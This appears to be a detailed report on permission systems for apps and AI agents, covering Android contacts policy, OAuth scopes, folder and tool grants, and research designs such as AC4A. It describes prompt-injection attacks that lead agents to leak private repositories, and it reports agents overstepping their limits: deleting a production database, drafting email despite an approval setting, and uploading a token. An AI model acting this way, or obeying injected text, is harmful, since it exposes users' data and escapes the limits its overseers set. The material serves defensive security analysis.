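A developer who wants full access to contacts has to say which features need the permission, choosing from a list of uses, and explain why the Contact Picker is not sufficient.

| Use on the form | Example |
|---|---|
| Contact management | Editing and organising all contacts |
| Calls and text messages | Displaying the contact list in a phone app |
| Call history | Showing which contact made each call |
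| Customer relationship management | Updating a business's notes on all its contacts |
| Call screening | Blocking spam, which requires knowing the saved contacts |
| Accessibility | Reading contacts aloud |
| Personal assistants | "Call them at" |
| Friend matching | Showing which contacts already use a social app |
| Backup or connecting another device | Restoring lost contacts |
| Auto-correct and auto-complete | A keyboard that knows contacts' names |
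| Selection by the user | Inviting one person or sharing a file |
| Other | |

In most of these cases, the app needs contacts that the user hasn't selected. A keyboard can't correct the spelling of a name it doesn't have, and a call blocker has to recognise a caller before the user touches the screen. A picker is meant for cases where the user chooses the contacts. Google tells developers on the same help page that apps which need contacts only for invitations or file sharing typically should not request the permission. The form can therefore list a use that Google will normally reject.

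Google doesn't let developers justify full access to contacts by pointing to a contact list of their own design. It once applied the same rule to photos, because it reasoned that an app with its own gallery needs only the photos people select there. Now a custom gallery still doesn't automatically qualify an app for full photo access, but the developer can try to show that the system picker is inadequate. Private apps and apps that manage company devices are exempt. Google's *Preview* also allows exceptions in "very rare cases", where an app has a highly compelling or critical feature and no other way to provide it.

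The contacts policy also bars an app from publishing the private details of people in the address book unless those people agree. But a store can't easily check what happens to data after an app has it. MacRumors' *Apple's New App Store Guidelines Restrict Apps From Harvesting Data* (2018) quotes an iPhone developer who could send a whole address book to "some random server" as soon as the user agreed, without Apple knowing where it went. Google can check much more easily whether an app requests the permission, since the developer has to list it in the app's manifest.

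### Precise location

Google requires apps to request the least detailed location and the shortest access that a feature needs. Google's *Minimum Scope* gives local news and regional weather as examples of features that need only an approximate position. An app that needs the precise position briefly, such as to tag a post or fill in a delivery address, must use the location button. Lasting precise access is for core features such as turn-by-turn navigation or tracking a run, and the developer must explain why neither the button nor an approximate position would be enough.

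Store locators are hard to classify because Google lists them under approximate location but also gives finding nearby shops as a typical use of the button. Miranda Carvalho, in *GoodBarber x Android 17*, describes a clearer case for keeping precise access. Apps made with GoodBarber's app builder can notify customers when they enter a chosen area. The customer doesn't tap anything at that moment, so a button can't replace the permission.

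### People who refuse

Even after an app passes Google's review, Google's policy forbids it from pressuring people to grant the permission, such as by locking out anyone who refuses. Developers must also make a "reasonable effort" to serve people who refuse. An app might let them type in a phone number or choose a photo in the system picker. GoodBarber's apps still work with an approximate position and show rounded distances such as "more than 1 km". Many of the Android apps tested in Germany in 2022 failed at this, so the requirement could matter a lot if Google enforces it.

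Apple's *App Review Guidelines* similarly prohibit apps from tricking or forcing people into giving unnecessary access. Apps should offer alternatives where possible, such as letting people type an address instead of sharing their location. Paid features must not depend on the user's agreement to data collection.

Apple also tells developers in its guidelines to use a picker or share sheet (the system menu for sending an item to another app) "where possible" instead of requesting full access to photos or contacts. Read literally, this is stricter than Google's test, because many apps could use a picker even if their developers would find it inconvenient. But the guideline has no list of accepted uses or declaration like Google's, so it leaves more to the judgement of Apple's reviewers.

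### The case for personal assistants

The "personal assistants" on Google's form are AI agents that carry out users' commands. An earlier version of the help page did not include the list of uses. Both versions name some kinds of app that typically need full access, including backup apps and keyboards, but assistants are not among them.

Suppose a driver tells a voice assistant to "call Maria". A picker would make the driver repeat that choice and look away from the road. Roesner and colleagues objected to permission prompts for much the same reason. The assistant also has to search the whole address book to find out whether there are two Marias, or which contact is "my sister". And for someone who can't easily see or touch the screen, a picker may be no help.

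### The case against

An assistant may also read emails, messages and web pages written by strangers, which can contain prompt injections, hidden instructions that the assistant may follow as if they came from the user. A backup app also reads every contact, but text in an email can't change what it does with them. Google's category therefore allows the widest access to contacts for the kind of program most exposed to untrusted text.

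The app also gets far more access than the task needs. In the earlier example of 400 contacts, calling Maria requires one phone number, but the permission covers all 2,400 details and remains in place after the call.

Google's other rules are more cautious about assistants than its contacts policy. To read text messages or call logs, an assistant generally has to be the phone's default assistant, and it must stop using the permission if the user chooses another. The contacts policy has no such condition, so several assistants on one phone could each have access to the full address book. Google also prohibits apps that plan and carry out actions autonomously from using the Accessibility API, an interface meant mainly for helping people with disabilities use their phones. Google clarified that rule and set 28 January 2026 as the deadline for complying.

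AppFunctions lets assistants call functions in other apps. AndroidDagashi's *455 2026-11-29* (2026) reports that the AppFunctions developer library has reached a stable release. From 14 April 2027, Google Play will prohibit developers from using these functions to deceive or manipulate AI agents. This rule gives Google grounds to act against a dishonest app, but not against a stranger who sends the user a malicious email.

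### A narrower way to make the call

Something has to search all the contacts to fulfill the driver's request, but it doesn't have to be the assistant. The operating system could take the name "Maria", find the match and place the call without revealing the number to the assistant. If there were two Marias, it could ask aloud which one the driver meant. Apple's Contact Access Button already works in a similar way. The system searches the contacts and gives the app access only to the one the user picks, although the user has to tap it.

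Under this design, an assistant influenced by an attacker could still look up one name after another, so the system would need to restrict lookups or tell the user about them. The design also wouldn't help with a request such as "invite everyone I climb with", where the assistant might have to compare contacts with old messages to work out whom to invite. Full access is easier to justify in that case, though the user could still check the list before the assistant sent anything.

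A typed request is a weaker reason for full access than a spoken one, because the user is already looking at the screen and could use a picker. But Android grants the contacts permission to the whole app, so an assistant that qualifies because of hands-free calls can also read the address book while it summarises a web page. Google's policy limits the data to purposes the user has agreed to, but the permission doesn't enforce this.

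Choosing "personal assistants" on the form doesn't guarantee approval, and Google's help page gives no separate criteria for assistants. It may not be clear how strictly Google judges assistant developers' explanations until after the rule takes effect in January.

The new contacts rule covers only reading. In *Android is locking down permissions*, Schenck (2026) writes that an app with permission to change contacts can currently change all of them. Such an app could replace a relative's details with a scammer's, as could an AI assistant that followed instructions in a malicious email. With Android 18, Google plans to limit most apps to adding or editing one contact at a time, and to reserve a new permission, MANAGE_CONTACTS, for apps such as contact managers. Google Play will require a declaration for that permission from 25 August 2027.

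## What agents can be granted today: files, accounts and tools

The argument for giving AI agents specific files, account contents and tools, as a photo picker gives an app specific photos, depends on four premises:

1. The resources a task needs can be named and granted separately.
2. Something the agent cannot alter enforces the limit.
3. Someone who knows what the task needs selects the resources at little cost.
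4. Limiting the resources limits the harm.

All four premises are less certain for agents than for photo pickers, because agents choose their own steps and may read text written by attackers. Written instructions, for example, don't satisfy the second premise. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a paper on how agents get permission to use tools, reports that a coding agent whose instructions prohibited destructive operations deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call.

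The first premise needs testing before the others, because nobody can select or enforce a narrow grant that a service doesn't offer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen had settings for the scope of the agent's access, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let people specify policies. These counts don't show how narrowly these products can limit access, which depends heavily on whether the agent is using a local file, an online account or a tool.

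### Files and working folders

Agents that work with files on a computer usually get access by folder. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work from the AI company Anthropic, can read and write files only in folders that the user has connected, according to *Get started with Claude Cowork*. Connecting a folder is a container grant, so it also covers anything the user saves there later. *Use Claude Cowork safely* suggests creating a dedicated working folder and keeping financial documents out of it.

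A folder grant limits which files an agent can reach but does little to limit what it can do with them. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* covers a version of the Claude desktop app for companies that run the model on another provider's platform. Administrators can restrict which folders users may attach, and the app checks each folder's real location so that a link can't lead outside the permitted folders. But inside an attached folder, the agent can read and change every file that the user can. An agent that only has to summarise some contracts could also edit them. Cowork asks before it permanently deletes a file.

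A user can share a single file with Cowork by dragging it into a project, which groups folders, instructions and memory for recurring work. Anthropic says the app copies the file into the project's first folder. The agent works on the copy, so it can't damage the original or see later changes to it. If the user drags in a folder instead, Cowork gets a container grant to the original folder. Every new session in the project starts with access to all the project's folders, including any that the user attached for an earlier task.

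Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has finer controls. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta, that set read, write or no access for particular folders and files. A programmer working on an online shop might use these rules:

| Location | Access |
|---|---|
| The project folder | Read and write |
| The project's "docs" folder | Read |
| Files in the project ending in .env, which often contain passwords | None |
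| The rest of the disk | None, except for the system files that common tools need |

A more specific rule overrides a broader one, and if two rules are for the same location, the one that denies access applies. The programmer can therefore share a folder but keep one file in it private, which the draft standard for browsers doesn't allow.

These rules identify files by name and location, so they can't detect a tax return that someone later saves in the project folder. A rule meant to cover every .env file can also miss some. On Linux and Windows, Codex may search for matching files before it starts work, and a setting limits how many folder levels it searches. A file below that limit could stay readable.

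The built-in "workspace" profile restricts where Codex can write. OpenAI's example adds a separate rule to stop it reading the rest of the disk, so someone who uses the built-in profile alone may leave their other folders readable. OpenAI's settings for its own staff, in *Running Codex safely*, are broader than the example for the online shop. They exclude the mode that removes all restrictions, but make a whole development folder writable. Programmers therefore don't have to change the settings whenever they switch projects, but an agent working on one project can alter another.

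Folder limits also apply only to some of the ways an agent can reach a file. Cowork can click and type in apps that the user has approved. Anthropic warns that this "isn't limited to the folders you've connected" and that Cowork's protection against deletion doesn't cover these actions. If a user connects one folder and then approves a word processor, Claude may be able to open any document that the word processor can. Codex's profiles similarly cover only the commands it runs on the computer. Its browser and connections to outside services have separate controls.

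### Accounts and OAuth scopes

Most large online services give other programs access to accounts through OAuth, a standard that spares users from sharing their passwords. Suppose an agent needs to find a delivery date in someone's email. The agent sends the user to the email provider's website, which displays the access the agent is requesting. If the user agrees, the provider issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent includes with each later request. The token carries OAuth scopes, labels that specify which requests the provider should accept. If the token has only a read-only scope for email, the provider will return messages but refuse to send any.

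That scope limits what the agent can do, but not which items it can reach. The agent needs one message, but its token works for the whole mailbox. In release notes for its desktop app, Anthropic (2026) describes a connector, a link to an outside service, that lets Claude search and read a user's Microsoft 365 email, calendar and files. The connector requests read-only access by default, and administrators can add more kinds of data, such as meeting transcripts. An agent with read-only access can't delete an email by mistake, but a successful prompt injection could make it read any message in the account.

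The same problem is more serious for payments. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that OAuth typically grants an operation such as "transfer" when the user's task implies something much more specific, such as transferring $100 to Bob. In *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, a draft for the OAuth working group, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found "fundamental mismatches" between OAuth and what agents need.

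OAuth can support narrower grants if a service defines them. Google Drive has a scope that lets a program read everything in a user's Drive, and a per-file scope, drive.file, that covers only files the program created or the user opened with it. When the user selects a document in Google's file picker, the program's token then works for that document. This is very similar to a phone's photo picker, except that Google's servers enforce the limit instead of the phone. If someone with 5,000 documents asks an agent to compare two builders' quotes, the per-file scope exposes only those two documents instead of all 5,000.

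The developer decides which scope to request, and a per-file scope would prevent agents from doing some of the things people want. For example, an agent can't search for a forgotten document if it has access only to documents the user has already picked. Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation* describes its Google Drive connector as a way for Claude to "search your Drive". The same documentation describes a narrower choice for GitHub, a service where programmers store code, which lets users add one repository (a project's collection of files) to a conversation.

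A choice in an agent's menu firmly limits what the agent can access only if its access token is equally narrow. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a fault in which some connectors requested broader OAuth scopes than a company's administrator had configured. Agents that people run on their own computers can be harder to limit. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues note in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, needs the user's account credentials to work with online services. If a credential is a password, the agent can do nearly everything the user can in that account.

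### Two GitHub tokens

GitHub offers both a broad and a narrow grant for the same work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) compares them for a coding assistant that uses GitHub's own agent tools to summarise the open issues, or reported problems, in one repository.

| | Classic token with the "repo" scope | Fine-grained token, read access only |
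|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Every repository the user can access | One |
| Usable tools that can write | 16 of about 40 | None |
| Tools the task needs | 2 | 2 |

If the user can access 50 repositories, the classic token allows roughly 2,000 combinations of a tool and a repository, but the task needs only two. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of an attack in which instructions hidden in a public repository led an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents. A fine-grained token limited to the public repository would have prevented the agent from reading the private ones.

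The narrow token is no longer enough when the task changes. If the user next asks the assistant to fix a failing build, it needs permission to write code, and the task after that may involve another repository. Each time, someone has to widen the token or create a new one, which people often avoid doing. A study that Parkinson and colleagues cite found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated scripts) had more access than they needed. Those scripts repeat the same steps, so their needs should be easier to predict than an agent's.

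Organisations can also give the agent its own account and share selected items with it. For example, Anthropic's Slack agent, Claude Tag, uses its own service accounts in channels, and an administrator chooses which GitHub repositories it can use. A service's ordinary sharing settings can then limit the agent to particular items, even if the service's OAuth scopes are broad. This works well for documents, calendars and code, which people already share with one another, but badly for a personal mailbox, where the user would have to forward each relevant message to the agent.

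### Tools and the records they touch

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to find and call tools provided by other software. A program called an MCP server lists the tools it offers, such as one for sending email, and carries out the agent's calls. Parkinson and colleagues cite a count of tens of thousands of MCP servers.

Agent products usually let people allow or block each tool. But a tool is an operation, and the agent supplies the details with each call. For an email tool, these include the recipient, the text and any attachments. *Options, Not Clicks* points out that a user who chooses "Always Allow" for this tool authorises all future emails, to anyone, with any attachment. The POSIX flag that Miller and colleagues criticised has the same defect.

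Cowork combines a setting for each tool with a mode for the whole task. Anthropic lists the results:

| Setting for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs; if the connector marks the tool as destructive, an automated check or a prompt comes first | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless an automated check flags the action | Runs |
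| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

Nothing in this table lets a user allow email to one customer and block it to everyone else. The prompts come closest, because the user can approve a single message to a single person. Each approval is in effect a narrow grant for one use, but the user has to be present and pay attention each time.

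Blocking a tool doesn't reliably protect a record either, because another tool may reach it. Anthropic warns that if a user sets one tool to "Always ask", Claude may be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking. The user has to work out which tools overlap and change the setting for each. A rule attached to the record itself would apply to every tool.

Some safeguards also depend on how a tool's developer has labelled it. Codex always requires approval for a connector's tool that is labelled destructive, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If the developer leaves the label off a tool that deletes records, this rule doesn't apply.

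### Five commercial agents in mid-2026

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested how such settings work in practice. In late May and early June 2026, they set up five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI with a test Gmail account or a local folder, where the agent allowed it. They gave each agent tasks under every available setting, then revoked its access and tried the tasks again.

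| Agent | Controls available to the user | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Sometimes skipped the prompt under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Prompts for access to folders and for deleting files | No way to revoke folder access in the app |
| ChatGPT chat mode | A prompt for every action that needs permission | No way to approve actions in advance |
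| ChatGPT agent mode | None | Could open Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Prompts, or an optional automatic review | The review applied to every tool in the session |

The researchers set the Claude chatbot's tool for creating email drafts to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft anyway, and the browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unwanted draft does little harm, but the user had no setting that let Claude use the tool and guaranteed an approval prompt.

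Anthropic has since begun to introduce such a setting, "Always ask". It is also making Auto the default mode on most of its paid plans. In Auto mode, a tool marked "Needs approval" runs without a prompt unless the automated check flags it, so the label is now misleading for anyone who keeps the default.

In Cowork, the researchers could not withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but an old session still had access when reopened, despite an on-screen warning that suggested otherwise. The only remedies they found were using the operating system's controls and uninstalling the app. On 23 June, Anthropic added a way to delete Cowork sessions. Since nobody can reopen a deleted session, deleting one should end its access to the folder, although the release notes don't mention this.

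In October, Anthropic changed Cowork again so that new tasks on its individual plans run on Anthropic's servers and reach the user's folders through the desktop app. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that these sessions lose access to local files while the app is closed. Closing the app therefore interrupts access quickly, but it affects every session and doesn't remove the grant. It also can't undo earlier access, because Anthropic's servers process any local file that a session opens.

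ChatGPT's agent mode worked through a browser on a remote computer, and Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for it. It could open Gmail freely, while ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before each such action. OpenAI may have changed this since June, but other browser agents face the same difficulty because a website usually lets a signed-in browser see and do everything the user can, with no scopes to limit it. Anthropic strongly advises against using Cowork's browser tools for anything involving sensitive information.

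These tests covered five products from two companies, and the researchers could not see how the software worked inside. Michael and Roesner report on a wider study with similar conclusions, Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents for a paper at a 2026 conference on human–computer interaction. Zhang and Wang found that permissions were too coarse and that options for revoking access were missing or deceptive. They also found that agents received broader access than users approved on screen. For instance, someone who approves a single email may already have given the agent a token for the whole mailbox.

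### Chasing an unpaid invoice

Suppose a self-employed designer asks an agent to find out why a customer hasn't paid and send a reminder. The table lists the narrowest grant the designer could reasonably expect for each resource.

| Resource | Narrowest likely grant | What else it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice, on a laptop | A copy in a dedicated folder | Nothing |
| A list of payments in Google Drive | That file, if the agent uses the per-file scope | Nothing |
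| Earlier emails with the customer | Permission to read email | Every other message in the mailbox |
| The reminder | Approval of one message | Nothing, but the designer has to check it |
| The customer's payment website | A signed-in browser | Everything the designer can see and do on the site |

The first premise therefore holds for local files and code repositories, and for online documents if both the service and the agent's developer support per-file access. It doesn't hold for most email or for websites that an agent uses through a browser. The designer could save the customer's emails in the dedicated folder, but would first have to find them, which is part of the work the agent was meant to do. Otherwise, software between the agent and the mailbox has to enforce the limit, as in AC4A, a research system that checks an agent's requests against permissions for particular resources.

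## Enforcing permissions over resources instead of tool calls

The argument's second premise is that something the agent cannot alter enforces the limit. *AC4A* (Access Control for Agents; Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes the fullest design for enforcing limits on particular resources. It covers both agents that call services directly and agents that use websites through a browser.

Most similar systems attach their rules to tools. *Progent* (2025) describes a system in which each rule covers a tool and can restrict the details of a call, such as the recipients of an email. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. As with Cowork's tool settings, someone has to write a suitable rule for every tool that can reach the same calendar. AC4A attaches the permission to the calendar itself. This moves much of the work from the person setting the limits to the application's developer, who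 describes which resources each call touches.

### Resources, actions and grants

An application that uses AC4A arranges its resources as a tree. For example, a calendar contains years, which contain months, which contain days. A file system contains folders, which contain files and more folders. Access to a resource includes everything below it, so permission to read 2026 covers October 2026.

A permission combines a set of resources with an action. The set can be a single day, or it can be specified with a question mark as a wildcard. For example, `Year(2026)::Month(?)::Day(15)` means the 15th of every month in 2026. Each application defines its own actions. Sharma and Grossman's calendar has "read", "create" for adding events, and "write" for changing or deleting them. No action includes another, so permission to write doesn't let an agent read.

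OAuth scopes for calendars are much coarser. Google's scopes distinguish viewing events from editing them, and the user's own calendars from other people's, but they don't limit access to a range of dates, such as October. One scope for add-ons covers only events that the user opens, much like the per-file scope for Drive.

The developer also supplies two functions. A permission function takes a call and computes what access the call needs. A difference function takes the access needed and one of the user's grants, and returns whatever the grant doesn't cover.

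### How AC4A checks a request

1. The agent makes a call, such as a request for all events between two dates, and AC4A intercepts it.
2. The permission function returns the resources and actions that the call needs.
3. For each action, AC4A starts with everything the call needs.
4. It goes through the user's grants for that action one at a time, subtracting what each covers.
5. If nothing remains for any action, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AC4A refuses it and shows the user what remains, which is the access they would have to add.

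Suppose the user lets an agent read October 2026 and create events on 15 October.

| Agent's request | Access needed | What remains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read events on 15 October | Read 15 October | Nothing | Allowed |
| Add an event on 15 October | Create on 15 October | Nothing | Allowed |
| Read events on 1 November | Read 1 November | 1 November | Refused |
| Read events from 26 October to 1 November | Read those seven days | 1 November | Refused |
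| Delete an event on 15 October | Write to 15 October | 15 October | Refused |

Both grants cover 15 October, but neither allows writing, so the agent can't delete the event. The request for a whole week fails because one day falls outside October, and with AC4A the agent has to ask again for the other six. Apple's limited photo library instead returns only the requested items that the app may see.

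Developers can choose how precise the permission function is. For a call that reads from 1 January to 15 February, the function could return those 46 days or round up to two full months. Rounding up is safe, but AC4A would then refuse an agent that had permission for only those 46 days. If the function returned only January, an agent with access to January could also read half of February.

Sharma and Grossman write that the check is safe as long as the difference function never returns resources outside those the call needed. Taken literally, that condition is too weak, because a function that always returned nothing would meet it, and the check would then approve every call. The function must also never omit a needed resource that the grant doesn't cover.

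### Hiding parts of a web page

For a browser agent, AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent has no permission to see or use. A configuration file links buttons, tables and other elements to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A compares these elements with the user's grants and puts a dark box marked with a cross over any that the grants don't cover. It checks again whenever the page or the grants change.

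The same element can display different data at different times, so the file can specify a value for AC4A to read from the page. Sharma and Grossman's file for Outlook assigns the calendar grid to whichever month the page's heading shows. This is only approximate, because the whole grid is assigned to one month even when it shows a working week like that of 28 September 2026, which runs into October.

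Sharma and Grossman present their design as one set of permissions for both kinds of agent. Their Outlook file doesn't fully achieve this, because it requires broader grants than the calendar example above. Clicking "New event" requires permission to create events in every year, presumably because nobody has chosen a date yet, and clicking "Save" requires permission to write to the chosen date. An agent allowed only to create events on 15 October could therefore add one through a direct call but not through the browser. To let the agent add it through the browser, the user would have to grant permission to create events in every year and to write to 15 October, and the write permission would also let the agent delete that day's events.

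Elements missing from the file stay visible. Sharma and Grossman chose this default because a page can have thousands of elements, and most, such as logos and headings, contain nothing private. But it reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of denying access by default, so leaving out a private element by mistake exposes it. For direct calls, a developer can instead require broad permission for any call not on the list.

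In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead check the requests that the browser sends to a website. They argue that limits on clicks are fragile because an agent can reach the same result in many ways. When they blocked an agent from opening the site Hacker News directly, it could still reach the site through a search engine. AC4A avoids part of this problem because it covers a listed element however the agent reached the page. But a box over a Delete button may not disable a keyboard shortcut for deleting.

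A request to a website has a more stable meaning than a click. On Amazon, for example, a particular type of request places an order, so ceLLMate can allow orders up to $50. This makes ceLLMate better suited than AC4A to controlling actions. But a website may send October and November events in one response, and ceLLMate can only allow or block the whole request, so AC4A is better suited to limiting what an agent reads.

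ceLLMate added between 7.25% and 15% to response times in tests, and it also needs someone to describe each site. Meng and colleagues listed 51 operations by hand for GitLab, a service for storing code. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that site owners publish rules for parts of their own pages, which could, for example, let an agent read an element but not click it.

### The two case studies

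Sharma and Grossman first demonstrated AC4A with a game of tic-tac-toe. The agent could play freely but needed permission to see or delete the records of earlier games. With read permission it could list the records but not delete them, and with write permission as well it could do both. The results were the same on the game's web page, where the history and the Delete buttons appeared as the user granted access.

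The check is stricter than necessary for lists. Listing games requires permission to read all games, so the check would refuse an agent with access to one specific game, even if that were the only game on record.

The other demonstration was a flight booking from Seattle to Salt Lake City on 29 June 2026, using Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. After the user granted read access to June, the agent could check the calendar for that month but not for July, and it couldn't add events. With read access to flights, it could search Expedia but not book. The user then allowed a booking on one flight, DL 1847, and separately let the agent read the credit card details. In the browser version, advertisements for car hire stayed covered because the grant was only for flights. The booking took four grants, and adding the trip to the calendar would have needed a fifth.

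These demonstrations show that AC4A can control real web pages, including those of companies that took no part in the work. They don't establish how reliably it does so, because Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves and reported no success rates, delays or tests with users. reSHARMA's *AC4A* code page lists more than 100 test scenarios but gives no results.

### What AC4A's protection depends on

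Sharma and Grossman consider the biggest practical limitation to be that someone has to write and maintain the mappings from calls and page elements to resources. Volunteers can do this for websites, as Sharma and Grossman did for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but a redesign can break their work. If Microsoft renamed the calendar grid, the mapping would no longer match it and the agent could see every event.

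An application update can also widen existing grants. If a calendar adds working hours under each day in its tree, an agent that already has access to a day can read that day's working hours without a new prompt to the user. Similarly, people with access to a shared folder can read a file that someone adds later.

Even an accurate mapping can leak information. Suppose an agent may read this week's events but not next week's, and one event is labeled "weekly". The agent can infer that the user has the same appointment next week. Sharma and Grossman say it is debatable whether this is a flaw in the calendar's permission function, but they don't consider it a failure of enforcement. A developer could hide the label from agents without access to later weeks, but would first have to notice the problem.

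*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that existing checks cover whether an agent may perform an operation, but not what it may do with a new resource that the operation returns. In AC4A, permission to create an event doesn't include permission to change it, so an agent that entered the wrong time couldn't correct the mistake without another grant. By contrast, iPhone apps with limited contacts access can edit any contacts they create.

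AC4A also has no simple way to set a spending limit. A developer who wanted to allow purchases under $200 would have to add them to the tree as a separate resource. Its permissions don't expire either. If a user lets an agent write to 15 October so that it can move one appointment, the agent can also delete others that day until the user removes the permission.

The framework enforces permissions but doesn't determine which ones a task should have. It can use a language model to suggest missing permissions, and in a setting called "YOLO" it adds them without asking the user. This setting breaks the second premise because an attacker who misleads the model can expand the permissions meant to contain the agent. Sharma and Grossman themselves describe the setting as insecure and suitable only for experiments or cases where a log is enough.

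Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and counted 12 as having deterministic enforcement, which in practice meant that ordinary code or the user decided whether an action was allowed. They did not count AC4A among the 12 because it relies on functions supplied by applications, and developers could use AI in those functions.

Sharma and Grossman promise only that AC4A correctly enforces the permissions it receives. They trust applications to describe their own calls accurately, just as people trust the Unix file system to apply file permissions. AC4A's checking algorithm uses no AI, and the sample permission functions in their paper are short, ordinary code. Michael and Roesner are right that nothing requires other developers to write theirs this way. Deterministic code can also be consistently wrong, for example if a function always leaves out February.

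### Access tokens, intermediaries and AI reviewers

A limit can also be part of the access token, or a language model can review each action as the agent works. The table compares these approaches with AC4A.

| Who checks | What the check can limit | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The service, using the access token | Whatever its scopes separate | The service checking the token correctly |
| Software between the agent and the service, such as AC4A | Any resource in the application's tree | Accurate mappings, and no way around the software |
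| A language model that reviews actions | Any action, including unexpected ones | The model's judgement each time |

A limit in the token is the hardest to bypass, because the service applies it whichever tool the agent uses. But as with bank transfers, a scope may leave out details such as the recipient. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a mail service can then check a token correctly and still let the agent write to the wrong person.

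Even choosing the narrowest scope can be difficult, because two scopes can each be narrower in a different way. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, compared the scopes for 517 Google services. To read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, a program can use either a scope that allows 286 operations, including changes to data, or a read-only scope that allows 565 operations across more services.

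A proposed extension to OAuth would let tokens include details such as an amount and a recipient. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) objects that each call would then need its own scope, and that some values aren't known in advance. For example, if a user asks an agent to transfer a quarter of their bank balance, the amount depends on the balance at the time.

Software such as AC4A can enforce finer permissions than the service's own scopes, but only if every request goes through it. An agent that also had the user's password or a broad token could contact the service directly and avoid the check, so the software has to keep those credentials away from the agent.

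In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested whether it matters where the check takes place. He gave five small language models 128 tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, and added malicious instructions to the material the models read. He recorded each model's next request, then replayed it with a broad token, two kinds of narrow token, and a separate program that checked the same limits.

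With the broad token, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the requests led to a harmful action, depending on the model. With either the narrow tokens or the separate program, none did, and no permitted request failed the check. The absence of harmful actions was almost guaranteed, because the researcher set the limits for each task and only requests outside them counted as harmful. The more useful result is that the separate program enforced the limits as well as the tokens did, although it was slower, typically responding in 14 to 24 milliseconds instead of about 2.

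A language model that reviews actions needs neither a resource tree nor a specific grant. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now uses one by default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. gu-log (2026) reports the results of Anthropic's tests from March:

- On 10,000 real tool calls, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%.
- It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had done more than the user wanted.
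- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real unwanted actions and 1.8% of the artificial leaks, but it wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls. The full system interrupts people much less than the first stage does alone, but it lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic may have improved it since March, but Michael and Roesner note that attackers can adapt to get past this kind of reviewer.

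A reviewer can still catch mistakes that a resource limit allows. In one case Anthropic describes, its agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate versions of the code) from a shared repository. An agent that has to edit the repository may need permission that also covers deletion, so only a judgement about what the user intended could have prevented the deletion. In another case, the agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A resource limit that kept the agent from reading the token would have prevented the upload.

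These methods can also protect against one another's failures. If an agent's calendar token is read-only, a faulty mapping in AC4A might let it read the wrong month, but the calendar service would still reject any attempt to delete events.

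## Who selects the resources when the agent plans the task

A token or a checking program can enforce only the limits that someone has chosen. The third premise of the argument for narrow grants is that someone who knows what the task needs selects the resources with little effort. Photo pickers satisfy this premise because the user already knows which photo to send, whereas an agent often learns which resources it needs only as it works.

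Suppose an airline cancelled a traveller's flight in March. The traveller had booked through a travel website and had to pay for a night in a hotel. They now ask an agent to "sort out my travel refund".

| Resource | Could the traveller name it at the start? |
|---|---|
| Booking confirmation | Yes, by searching for the travel website's name |
| Cancellation email | Yes |
| Card statement showing the payment | Only if they remember which card they used |
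| Refund form | No, because the booking terms decide whether the airline or the website handles the claim |
| Later statement showing a partial refund | No, unless they have already noticed the payment |
| Hotel receipt | No, if they don't know that they can claim for the hotel |
| Bank details | No, because the company may simply refund the card |

The traveller could find the two emails in about a minute. What else the claim needs depends on what those emails contain and what the company asks for later. Suppose the mailbox holds 8,000 messages and the finished claim uses four of them. Permission to read all email would expose 2,000 times as many messages as the task needs, but the two emails the traveller can name wouldn't be enough.

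### Picking items and approving additions

If the traveller picks the two emails and the agent can reach nothing else, a mistake or a prompt injection can expose very little. But the agent cannot continue once it needs the card statement, so picking items first works for this task only if the traveller can add more later.

Sharma and Grossman make it easier to add grants in AC4A by letting users describe them in ordinary words, such as access to July's calendar. A language model writes the formal permission, which the user can check and change before it takes effect. But grants can overlap. If the traveller approves the March statement and later every statement from this year, removing the March grant doesn't end access to March.

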